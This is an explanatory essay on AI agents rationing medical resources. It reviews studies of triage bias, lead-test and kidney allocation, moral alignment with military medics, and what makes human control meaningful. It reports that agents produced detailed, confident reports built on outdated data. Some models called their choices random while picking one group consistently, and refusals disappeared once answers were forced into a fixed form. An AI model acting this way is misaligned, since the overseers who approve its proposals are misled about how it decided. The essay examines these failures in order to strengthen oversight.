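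Accuracy on tidy cases probably overstates how well an agent would handle messy ones, such as those after an earthquake, when many details would be missing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that a clinician has already selected the relevant facts in a benchmark case. It cites an experiment in which people with a model's help did no better than people without AI. The models often named the right condition during the conversation, but they failed to ask for a missing detail, or the right answer didn't make it into the final decision.

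### A thousand lead tests for three cities

These are all patient-level tests, and the best evidence on supply-level allocation comes from a non-emergency task. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked five set-ups of commercial AI systems to divide 1,000 blood tests for lead poisoning among the neighbourhoods of Chicago, and did the same for New York and Washington. The request listed four criteria: the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of high results per 1,000 tests, and the share of residents with public health insurance. The systems had to find the data themselves, and some searched for more than 20 minutes.

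Afane and colleagues scored each system by how many of a city's three neediest areas the system ranked in its top three, for a total of nine targets per system.

| System | Targets found (of 9) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, Deep Research | 6 | 19.6 minutes |
| ChatGPT 5, Agent Mode | 5 | 23.0 minutes |
| Claude 4.5, Extended Thinking | 5 | 2.6 minutes |
| Claude 4.5, Deep Research | 3 | 11.8 minutes |
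| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Deep Research | 2 | 3.1 minutes |

The average was just under half. None of the systems put West Englewood, one of Chicago's two worst-affected areas, in its top three. In Washington, ZIP code 20011 has nearly twice the lead problem of any other, yet two systems left it out of their top three. The systems often cited old figures when the same source had newer ones, and they relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving data. Their reports still looked detailed and well supported, so an official who read only the reports might have approved them.

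The answer key is partly to blame. It comes from a priority score that the researchers devised, and the request did not tell the systems how to weight the four criteria. The paper also gives two versions of the weights. When insurance and lead exposure have a correlation of 0.6, public insurance has a weight of 0.3 in the text but 0.6 in the algorithm. The two systems that omitted 20011 may have been following the instructions, since they sent their largest shares to two areas where lead exposure is below the city average but more than 40% of residents have public insurance, which the request had called "a strong indicator of community vulnerability". An agency can avoid this problem by writing down the weights, and a spreadsheet can then do the ranking.

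### Bias in emergency records

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a twin-pair test on records of adult visits to the Boston emergency department from 2011 to 2019. They added invented first names, because the records had none, and copied each record with the sex and name switched. They left cases such as pregnancy unpaired, because a switch would make no sense. Five models of different sizes, each from a different company, assigned ESI levels to 9,346 pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that flipped under three sets of conditions, and the number of flips that gave the female version the less urgent level for every flip that gave it to the male version.

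| Model | Standard instructions | Told to ignore demographics | Name, age and sex removed | Flips against women per flip against men (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

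The third column suggests that much of the difference between models in the first column is noise rather than bias. Once the name, age and sex are removed, the two twins should have identical text, so any remaining flips should be inconsistency. Nearly all of Gemini's flips disappeared, which indicates that they were reactions to the patient's name, age or sex. The 0.5% that remained is about what Young and Matthews found when they ran identical cases twice (0.4%). DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often without this information as with it, and Nemotron flipped more often without it.

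DeepSeek is still biased, because about 765 of its roughly 1,120 flips went against the woman and about 355 against the man. The imbalance is about 410 pairs, or 4.4% of all pairs. The same calculation gives about 1.7% for Gemini. These percentages are smaller than the overall flip rates, but the bias would still affect many patients in a busy hospital. Random variation between runs would also affect many patients, and those of either sex could fairly complain if their priority depended on which run they got.

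Telling the models to ignore demographics did not work well. With this instruction, Gemini's flips were split more evenly between the sexes but were no less frequent, DeepSeek barely changed, and GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral became far more erratic. Removing the identifying details worked well for Gemini but also removed age, which doctors need.

A hospital that compared only totals could miss all of this, because DeepSeek put women in the top two levels almost as often as men. The difference was 2.4 percentage points, within the 5 points the study had set as acceptable. Gemini matched the nurse's level 44% of the time and was within one level 93% of the time, but these scores don't show that it moved 78% of level 1 patients, who need immediate life-saving treatment, down to level 2. Lee and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o also underused level 1.

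Young and Matthews caution that assessing a vignette differs from real triage. A nurse can see whether a patient is struggling to breathe or able to walk, and the vignettes leave that out. Nurses' own decisions may not be neutral, either. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate the triage decisions in French hospital records, then tested by switching patients' sex. The model's decisions changed with the patient's sex, which suggests that sex also influenced the recorded decisions, though the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about bedside care without further checks.

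### Repeatable answers that depend on the wrong facts

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) separated noise from bias more cleanly. The researchers first ran ten open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, five times each on 352 records of children in an emergency department. Seven models gave identical answers every time. A small version of Google's MedGemma gave the same answer across all five runs for fewer than 4% of the children, and the researchers left it out of the bias tests.

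They then added one line to each record, such as the child's race, insurance or need for an interpreter. The instructions listed these attributes and told the model not to use them. A larger version of MedGemma had always given the same answer when a record was repeated unchanged, but adding a line about race or language changed its answer about 40% of the time, and about 30% of the time the change was more than one level. On a second set of cases, from the ESI handbook, it changed its answer 29% of the time but rarely by more than one level. Models that were larger or had medical training did not reliably do better.

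This test differs slightly from the twin-pair test because it compares a record that has an extra line with one that doesn't. Some models seem to react to any extra line. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its rating for 19% of children when the line said that the family spoke English, which should be irrelevant to triage. Comparing the effects of two different lines gives better evidence of bias. "English" made the model's rating less urgent for 14% of children and more urgent for 5%, while "Requires interpreter" made it less urgent for 9% and more urgent for 17%. A more urgent rating might help a child whose parents can't explain the symptoms, but in a shortage it would push other children down the queue.

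Aljohani and colleagues also trained a version of the same small model on about 117,000 triage cases. Across all the added lines, its answers changed 5% of the time, compared with 16% before training. It still responded to important information, choosing a more urgent level in every case when a line said that the child was having a seizure. This is encouraging for hospitals with many past records, but a disaster agency has few records of past rationing decisions to train on, and it might not want an agent to copy them.

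When the added line described a night or weekend surge of patients, the trained model lowered the urgency for 10.5% of children, compared with 6.5% for an ordinary weekday, although a surge does not make a child less ill. But a line about overcrowding had the opposite effect (6%, compared with 10% for a quiet period), so the model may be reacting to wording rather than showing a general tendency to lower standards under pressure.

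### Forced choices between strangers

*KillBench* (2026), a much blunter test by the AI company White Circle, ran more than 1.35 million trials on 15 models in April 2026. Each trial described four people who were identical except for one attribute, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone, and the model had to pick one. In some of the 20 scenarios it chose whom to save, and in others it chose a military target. An unbiased model would choose each person about 25% of the time, but none of the 15 did so throughout the test. For example, models were much more likely to choose people without a phone as targets than people with one.

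Many of the scenarios are not medical, and all of them withhold every fact that a doctor would use. Because the four people differ only in an irrelevant attribute, a model can only choose by that attribute or at random, so the test measures how models break ties. Deciding who should get a ventilator involves more than breaking ties, but ties can be common in rationing, as the simulation of New York's broad priority bands showed. Language models seem to be bad at choosing randomly. White Circle found that models often described their choice as random while picking the same religion or nationality more than 40% of the time. An agent should therefore use an ordinary random-number generator to break ties, which is easy to set up.

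Refusals also depended on the answer format. Many models declined to choose when they answered in ordinary prose, but refusals mostly disappeared when they had to fill in a fixed form. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 41% of rescue choices in prose and none with the form, while GPT-5.4 went from 13% to none. A few models, including Mistral Large, refused more often with the form. Agents use fixed forms to operate other software, so an agency that sees a chatbot decline to choose between patients cannot assume that an agent built on the same model would also decline.

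Tests of organ allocation involve more realistic choices. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records of US kidney patients to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which are now old models. For each of 20 kidneys, a model received 15 medically compatible candidates. In one task it chose the best candidate, and in the other it ranked all 15. Candidates scored one point for each candidate ranked below them, so scores ranged from 0 to 14, with an average of 7.

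GPT-4o looked fair in the first task. Over 300 trials with the full records, it picked white candidates 120 times, Black candidates 95 times and Hispanic candidates 59 times, close to the 123, 90 and 60 expected from their shares of the list. In the rankings, however, it gave white candidates an average of 6.5 points and Hispanic candidates 7.7. Claude gave Hispanic candidates the highest average of the four larger ethnic groups, at 8.1, but picked them first only 44 times, compared with the 60 expected from their share.

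The candidates differed in waiting time, distance from the donor and other factors, so an uneven result does not prove that a model used ethnicity. Claude's two results may be consistent with each other, because a group whose members often rank second can have a high average rank and few first places. But when there is one kidney, only the patient ranked first receives it. A fairness check therefore has to test the same kind of decision the agent will make in use, because an agent may pass when it ranks candidates but fail when it chooses one recipient.

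### The same facts in a different context

An agent in a crisis would make many decisions in a row, often with access to its earlier answers. *Same Facts, Different Updates*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests how seeing an earlier answer affects a model's next one. A model read a brief clinical description of two people and gave the probability that each should receive a resource. It then read the same scenario with one extra sentence of contrasting patient information. In one version, the model could see its first answer, and in the other it started afresh.

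In three of the four models, the new sentence had a different effect depending on whether the earlier answer was visible. Often it shifted the probabilities towards one patient when the earlier answer was visible and towards the other when it was not. Two agents with the same rules and the same facts could therefore favour different patients because one had been asked an hour earlier. Wiping the agent's memory before each decision would remove this effect, but the agent may need to know what it has already promised and to whom. It would probably be safer to give it a list of past allocations without its earlier reasoning, though this would also need testing.

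The wording of a scenario can affect a model's choices as much as memory does. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, November 2026) reports a small experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The model played the emergency-supply manager of one hospital and chose whether to transfer a batch of supplies to another hospital or keep it. The other hospital's manager faced the same choice. In one version, a regional arrangement covered both hospitals, and in the other, each had its own local arrangement. The researchers expected more sharing under the regional arrangement. They described each situation with five kinds of background information and in four formats: prose, bullet points, a table and reworded prose.

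The goal was *selective robustness*, meaning that the answer should change when the facts change but not when only the wording does. With background that explained how the two hospitals were related and which rule applied, Sol came close to this. Terra responded to the wording as well as the facts. In one local situation, where the background spelled out the manager's responsibilities, Terra's probability of a transfer was 89.9% with the reworded prose and at most 0.9% with the other three formats.

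That is one extreme result among 40 combinations for the model. No independent readers checked that the four formats meant the same thing, so the reworded prose may have hinted at a duty to share. Greiche and colleagues present the experiment as demonstrating a method, and it covers one scenario and two models from the same family. But both models were recent, and the task was closer to the work of a supply hub than anything in *KillBench*. An agency that rewrites its agent's instructions for clarity should rerun the old cases before using the new version.

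### Agents that follow a written protocol

A defender of allocation agents could reply that most of this is irrelevant because nobody would ask a real agent to choose between four strangers based on their phones. The agent would have a written protocol for deciding who comes first, a lottery for ties and a person to call when the protocol doesn't cover a case.

This is a good answer to *KillBench*, and a fair one to the kidney study, which gave the models no official rule for choosing among the candidates. It also fits the results of *PSEBench* (June 2026), which asked 15 models to sort reports of patient-safety incidents by the clauses of a written rule. GPT-5.5 reached the right verdict 94.6% of the time and GPT-5 90.2%. A current model can apply a clear rule quite reliably when it has complete facts.

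The reply is weaker against Aljohani's study, where the models had the definition of every triage level and a list of attributes they must not use, and still changed their answers. The kidney study also included a simple rule-following test. A donor and a candidate counted as compatible if their blood types matched, their heights were within 12.5 cm and their weights within 15 kg. The three models were right only 80–88% of the time, even with these criteria in their instructions. Today's models would surely do better, but there is still no reason to use one for a check that a spreadsheet would get right every time.

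Protocols also require facts that may be missing. In *PSEBench*, GPT-5.5 scored 82 out of 100 at noticing missing information, on a measure that penalises both overlooked gaps and false alarms. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 36.5, although it got 79% of the verdicts right. This combination is worrying in a disaster, because the weaker model would often reach a confident verdict on an incomplete record.

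So a protocol reduces the room for bias and inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. Most of what remains arises when the agent interprets patient records, such as when it decides whether a cancer is advanced enough to count or whether a note about breathing means level 1 or level 2. If the agent only extracts such facts and a formula ranks the patients, testers can run the twin-pair test on each extracted fact, which is easier than testing a whole allocation. Either way, they should test the complete agent with the instructions, memory and output format it will use, since changing any one of these has changed the answers in experiments.

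The hub with 20 ventilators could do a basic version of this in an afternoon. Its staff could run the same requests many times, swap the names of the three hospitals, change the order in which they appear and paste the data as a table instead of prose. The split should stay at 9, 6 and 5, and each hospital's share should depend on its request, not its name. Then they could raise hospital C's need from 8 to 12 and check that the agent changes the split to roughly 8, 5 and 7.

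## Whose values the agent applies

Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would benefit from it equally, but years of smoking contributed to one patient's kidney failure. A tester can check whether an allocation agent identifies the smoking history, gives the same answer when asked again and ignores the patients' names. There is no agreed answer about who should get the kidney, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether blame should count.

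A hospital can compare the agent's choice with that of an individual, such as the doctor on duty, with that of most people in a survey, or with the result of a protocol that a hospital or government has adopted. These can conflict. A doctor may privately think that smokers should wait, and most of the public may agree, while the protocol ranks patients only by their chance of survival. Calling a model "aligned with human values" therefore means little until someone specifies which humans. The evidence on this comes from written scenarios and virtual-reality exercises, not from real patients.

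### Blame and the kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested language models on kidney scenarios that earlier researchers had given to people. Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet that may have contributed to the illness. The study covered 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. Seven of them ran both with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model works through a problem in text before it answers, which made 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version ten times, with its memory cleared in between, as if it were ten separate participants.

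People and models rated Patient B almost equally responsible for the habit, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 respectively on a scale from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible). Reasoning models also gave ratings close to people's on whether B was responsible for the illness and for missing out on the kidney, while the other models rated B less responsible.

People and models differed sharply over who should get the kidney. In this part of the study, B had given up the habit, and participants could choose A, choose B or let chance decide. People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2%, leaving about 29% for the lottery. Reasoning models chose A only 9.4% of the time, and models without reasoning 24.7%. Most model configurations chose the lottery almost every time. Llama 4 Scout was the main exception, choosing A in nearly every trial. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern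 but gave the kidney to B about 20% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues call this the *judgment-consequence gap* because the models judge that a patient is responsible but do not let that judgement affect who gets treated. The models seem to have noticed the habit and connected it with the decision; failing to do either would have been an error. When a reasoning model blamed B and still chose a lottery, it usually acknowledged the blame in its written reasoning and then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. The models also rated allocation by past behaviour as unfair, at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. The written reasoning fits both the ratings and the choices, although such reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer.

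So the difference is moral. People who choose A seem to think that a patient who helped to cause the illness should bear more of the consequences. Those who prefer a lottery think that equal need gives both patients an equal claim. Philosophers have defended both views, and Hosseini and colleagues do not endorse either. The rationing rules in the earlier sections do not deduct points for drinking or smoking, and Utah's antibody calculator even gave extra points for obesity, because obesity raised the risk of hospitalization. On this question, the models may be closer to the written rules than the public is.

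A habit can also matter because it affects recovery, regardless of blame. In a version about hip replacements, smoking had not caused the disease but made recovery harder. Claude Haiku without reasoning gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of these trials, although it had chosen a lottery every time for kidney disease and lung cancer. The average across all models rose only from 16% for kidneys to 23% for hips, which was not a statistically significant difference. A protocol should still specify whether staff may use a habit to predict recovery, because "ignore the patient's lifestyle" and "maximise survival" can lead to different choices.

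What B had known also affected the models' choices much more than people's. Models without reasoning chose A 37.4% of the time when B had known the risk, but 12.6% when neither B nor most people in the community had easy access to the information. People's answers hardly changed. Bad advice, whether from a person or an AI agent, had about the same effect on the models as no information. An agent that chose this way would favour patients from poorly informed communities. That may well be just, but a hospital that installed the agent would be adopting a policy on who gets treated without having discussed it.

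A supervising clinician could easily misread such an agent. One who thinks blame should count might see the agent describe a patient as responsible for the illness and expect it to give the kidney to the other patient. Hosseini and colleagues warn that agreement about responsibility can create false confidence about allocation. A clinician who objects to punishing patients might see the same description and wrongly conclude that the agent is biased against drinkers. The clinician has to test the agent's allocations to find out how it will use its moral judgements.

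The lottery result may not hold for real patient records. An earlier kidney study by the same three researchers and a colleague found that models rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their new scenarios, in which the two patients differ only in the habit and its medical effects are equal. Real patients nearly always differ in other ways, which a model could use to choose between them. The human answers also came mainly from educated people in Western countries, so the gap might be wider or narrower elsewhere.

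### A panel of five doctors

A hospital might prefer to compare its agent with professionals. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu et al., 2025) compares three models, all now old, with the majority view of five doctors on 44 yes-or-no cases written for the study. The cases are about patient autonomy and concern matters such as consent and confidentiality. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses to go to hospital, and the question is whether the ambulance crew should take him anyway. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about rationing.

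The measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows the results before and after the researchers revised the instructions and questions.

| Model | Cases matching the doctors, before | After | κ before | κ after |
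|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 38 of 44 | 0 | 0.73 |

Before the rework, the models agreed with one another (κ = 0.73) about as well as the doctors did (κ = 0.77), but the models and doctors often disagreed with each other. A second model that confirms the first one's ethical judgement therefore gives a hospital little assurance that doctors would agree.

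The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers kept adjusting the wording until further changes resolved no more disagreements, and they measured the result on the same 44 cases. One case asked whether a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old girl whose teacher had brought her in with a broken elbow, and Gemini answered yes. It answered no when the reworked question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The new wording points to the answer. This kind of tuning works when someone already knows which answer the doctors want, but in a crisis, the hard cases are often those that no panel has discussed yet.

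### Stricter standards for a fair share

Even where nobody is to blame, people and models can disagree about how equal a division has to be. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with 150 people on a task unrelated to medicine. Four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the participant, playing one of the pirates, says whether their share is acceptable or they would like to swap with another pirate.

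One standard of fairness is *proportionality*:

value of my share ≥ value of everything ÷ number of people

In one example, the treasure is worth $236 to the participant, so a proportional share is worth at least a quarter of that, or $59. A trophy and a jacket worth $73 together meet this standard. *Envy-freeness* is stricter because it also requires that no other pirate's share be worth more than $73 to the participant. Weaker standards exist because some items, such as the trophy, can't be divided. One accepts any share that would reach $59 if a single item were added.

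About half the time, people accepted a share that met only a weaker standard. Most models accepted such shares far less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. The models' individual answers matched people's 55–67% of the time, and the matches were concentrated in cases where people agreed with one another, such as very small or very large shares. Newer models didn't match people's answers more closely. GPT-5.6 Terra matched 61% of them, while Phi-4, a small and much older model, matched 67%.

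Ventilators can't be divided, so a split can't always match the hospitals' exact proportional shares. At the hub with 20 machines, a split in exact proportion to the requests would give hospital B 6.25 machines, and the proposal gives it 6. If B had its own agent negotiating with the hub, and that agent strictly insisted on the full share, it could reject a split that B's managers would have accepted and delay the delivery to all three hospitals. This is a risk to test for rather than a prediction, because Han and colleagues did not study need or prior disadvantage, which are both central to medical rationing.

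The standard a model applied also depended on the question. The researchers analysed the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly checked it for proportionality or envy. When asked whether to swap, their reasoning mostly concerned their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. An official who asks an agent "is this split acceptable?" instead of "would another split be better?" may therefore change the ethical rule without noticing. Han and colleagues suggest requiring the model to report the criterion it used.

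Training on human answers did not solve the problem. Phi-4 improved on some questions by copying the most common human answer, and another model, Gemma 3, became much worse at questions about swapping. Copying the most common answer also fails to reflect divided opinion. A model that always gave the kidney to Patient A would match the most common answer in Hosseini's study, but nearly a third of participants chose something else.

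### Matching the agent to one medic

An agent that copies a single person does not have to average conflicting views. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has been trying this in battlefield medicine. Its *In the Moment* describes a programme that investigates whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions, where experts disagree, to an AI system aligned with them.

The researchers first have to measure how a medic decides. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, used questionnaires and short dilemmas, such as one with two casualties and five possible courses of action. A medic who cares most about the number of survivors might treat several moderately injured soldiers before one with severe wounds. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision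 Making*, report results for four attributes:

- *Merit focus* is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far the medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- *Personal safety* is the priority that the medic gives to staying out of danger.
- *Search or stay* is the preference for looking for more casualties over treating those already found.

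The simplest way to steer a model to such a profile is to describe the profile in the instructions. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates this with a scenario in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unsteered model treats the thief first. When the instructions say to weigh moral desert heavily, the model treats the other person first, on the grounds that he has more "moral merit". The demonstration uses scenarios from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which labels each answer by the attribute it expresses because there is often no right answer.

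Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, leave the final choice to arithmetic. The model reads a definition of each attribute and five similar past examples, and then scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, with reasons. An ordinary formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile:

distance = √[(merit score − merit target)² + (affiliation score − affiliation target)²]

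The table shows how this applies to the thief, using invented numbers. Medic 1's merit target is 0.9 and medic 2's is 0.2. Both have an affiliation target of 0.1.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from medic 1 | Distance from medic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the person who intervened | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Treat the thief | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

The agent would treat the person who intervened if it copied medic 1, and the thief if it copied medic 2. Staff can inspect the scores to see why, which is an advantage over a model that outputs only a choice. But this calculation leaves out the severity of the injuries, which would affect the result only if one of the attributes covered it. Adams and colleagues tested the method on general moral questions and chatbot preferences, not on triage.

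In the military triage scenarios, McVay and colleagues found that the steered AI matched its target better than an unsteered version on all four attributes. They recruited 75 military participants, most of them combat medics, and report trust results for up to 64. Each participant completed the dilemmas, then reviewed decisions from several AI systems, some aligned with their own profile and some not, and rated their trust in each system.

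The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned and unsteered systems, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because a slight preference can decide a choice between two options. Participants also could not choose to keep the decision themselves, so the 85% does not show that medics would delegate decisions about real patients.

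Earlier results from the programme were mixed. In a study with 32 participants, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. After revising the scenarios, they found one for the priority on saving the most lives but not for the priority on patients' later quality of life. They found it for both after changing how they scored the profiles. Rescoring data after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, though McVay's results also suggest a link.

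British researchers ran their own trials with the programme's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 account by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, participants completed triage scenarios at a desktop and then in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities did or did not match theirs and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The account does not include results.

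Hiding the AI makes scientific sense because it stops prejudice for or against machines from affecting the answers. Cohn's participants also did not know whether they were judging a person or a machine. But a medic would want to know this before delegating, because a human colleague who makes the same choices on paper can also notice that a casualty has turned grey and explain the decision to the family. People who approved of an unnamed medic's choices did not necessarily agree to let software make them.

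### Deciding alike as a reason to delegate

An agent that decides as a person would does not necessarily deserve to have decisions delegated to it. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, while trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust for the programme as willingness to delegate difficult decisions. Cohn and colleagues, however, measure trustworthiness by the alignment score, so an agent that copied a reckless medic would be rated highly trustworthy for that medic, regardless of what happened to the patients.

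None of these experiments measured whether patients would have done better, which would have been difficult because the researchers chose dilemmas with no agreed right answer. A real shortage also involves decisions that do have better and worse answers, such as judging whether a patient is bleeding internally. A medic who has seen that an agent shares her priorities may trust it on those decisions too, even though shared priorities don't make its judgments more accurate.

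*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate weighs how far the agent's values differ from their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions it can take. Trusting an agent with any problem that might arise would require nearly perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs, which is rarely realistic. At the hub, an agent could share the officer's values exactly and still send hospital C too few ventilators because the hospital's data was six hours old. The mistake would be easier to catch if the agent could only draft the order and not dispatch the truck.

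The medic's own values may also be a poor model for the agent. Suppose two soldiers from different units have equally serious injuries, and the medic treats the one from her own unit first. If half the medics come from each unit and all have this habit, neither unit does better overall. But if an agent that copies one of these medics runs at every aid station, the other unit's soldiers wait every time. Loyalty to her comrades might excuse the medic, but it would not excuse the agent, which has no comrades.

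A reasonable defence of the programme is that it is meant for decisions on which experts disagree, and that an agent that ignored the disagreement would still apply somebody's values, probably those its developer trained into it. Turek writes of matching the attributes of "trusted humans" and of using the alignment score to establish appropriate trust, not simply more trust. DARPA says the programme can align algorithms with groups as well as individuals, and that it includes specialists in philosophy, law and policy. Measuring a medic's preference for her own unit also doesn't mean approving of it, and a bias has to be measured before anyone can remove it.

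This answers the objection that aligning an agent with a person is pointless, but someone still has to choose the trusted humans and decide which of their preferences the agent should copy. That choice will matter more if people stop checking individual decisions. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, a company that builds these systems, describes the aim of the programme's second phase as "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which nobody approves or watches each decision. That phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity.

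### Taking the profile from a protocol

An adopted protocol is probably the best target of the three for rationing. Patients can read it, object to it and hold someone responsible for it, which they can't do with the private preferences of whichever medic took the test. The medic's profile could still guide decisions the protocol doesn't cover, such as whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found.

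The method of Adams and colleagues could accommodate this, because the target is a list of numbers that a committee could set in advance. But the committee would need to understand the formula. If it set the affiliation target to zero to prevent favouritism, the formula would steer the choice towards whichever option helps the medic's own unit least. To make affiliation irrelevant, the committee would have to leave it out of the calculation.

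The hub's protocol for dividing stock should also settle, before a shortage, whether a hospital's past decisions affect its share. Suppose hospital B had turned down money for a ventilator stockpile the year before. The officer at the hub might think B should now get fewer than six ventilators, while the agent might agree that B was at fault and still propose six. There is a good case for six, since B's patients had no say in the decision about the stockpile.

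## What makes human control meaningful

An adopted protocol tells an allocation agent what to aim at, but someone still has to stop the agent when it goes wrong. At the hub this looks easy, because no ventilator leaves the warehouse until the officer releases the order. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this kind of arrangement is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

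1. The agent can only propose.
2. A person must approve each proposal before anything happens.
3. Someone whose approval is necessary can prevent a bad outcome.
4. So a person is in control.

Step 3 is the weak one because the officer can prevent a bad outcome only if they notice that it is bad, and the power to refuse doesn't help them notice. If an officer releases every order for a month, the agent may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped reading the proposals. The list of approvals would look the same in either case.

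*Meaningful human control* means that people have the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and can be held accountable for it. Most of the evidence on whether people achieve this comes from trials in which doctors worked through written cases, usually to make a diagnosis. None of it comes from rationing in a real crisis.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions.

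*Tracking* means that the whole system, including its software and operators, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons, including in situations that haven't happened yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It performed well until it misclassified a husky in snow.

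The proportional split at the hub has a similar flaw, because it tracks requests rather than need. If hospital A padded its request from 14 to 18, the split would change from 9, 6 and 5 to 10, 6 and 4. Hospital C would lose a machine even though no patient's condition had changed.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the agent's developer knows that it treats a six-hour-old figure as current, but assumes that officers check the dates. The officer expects to take the blame for a bad allocation, but assumes that the agent would flag old data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap, because neither person both understands what the agent does and recognizes their own responsibility for its effects.

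On this account, meaningful control doesn't strictly require a person to approve each decision either. Minnesota's antibody platform referred patients instantly, without anyone approving each referral, but it was arguably under meaningful control if the officials who set its rules understood how it would behave and accepted responsibility for it. An officer who approves splits without understanding them has less control than those officials would have had.

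Human control also doesn't guarantee a good decision. A manager who knowingly sets the agent to favour a friend's hospital controls it, although meeting the two conditions would at least make it clear who is to blame.

### Five tests for the officer at the hub

These conditions are too abstract to put in a procurement contract, but they suggest five practical tests.

| Test | What the officer needs | How the hub could fail |
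|---|---|---|
| Information | The requests, the rule behind the split and the age of each hospital's data | The screen shows only "9, 6, 5" |
| Time | Long enough to phone hospital C | The truck leaves in two minutes |
| Competence | An understanding of what the rule rewards and what it leaves out | Training covered only which buttons to press |
| Authority | Permission to change the split, and no punishment for doing so in good faith | A change needs a manager's signature but an approval doesn't |
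| Workable alternative | Another plan that could go ahead today | The only other choice is to send nothing |

Failing one test can make passing the others useless. An officer who sees that C's data is six hours old, but has no time to phone, knows the plan may be wrong and approves it anyway.

The hub could provide a workable alternative with little effort. Whether C's true need is 4, 8 or 12, the proportional rule gives A at least 8 machines, B at least 5 and C at least 3. The officer could send those 16 immediately and hold the other four until C reports. Software that offers only "approve" and "reject" does not show the officer this option.

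Authority is harder to secure because it depends on what happens to people who use it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. An officer with similar fears might feel safer approving a bad plan than changing it, even with the formal authority to change it.

### Green's objection

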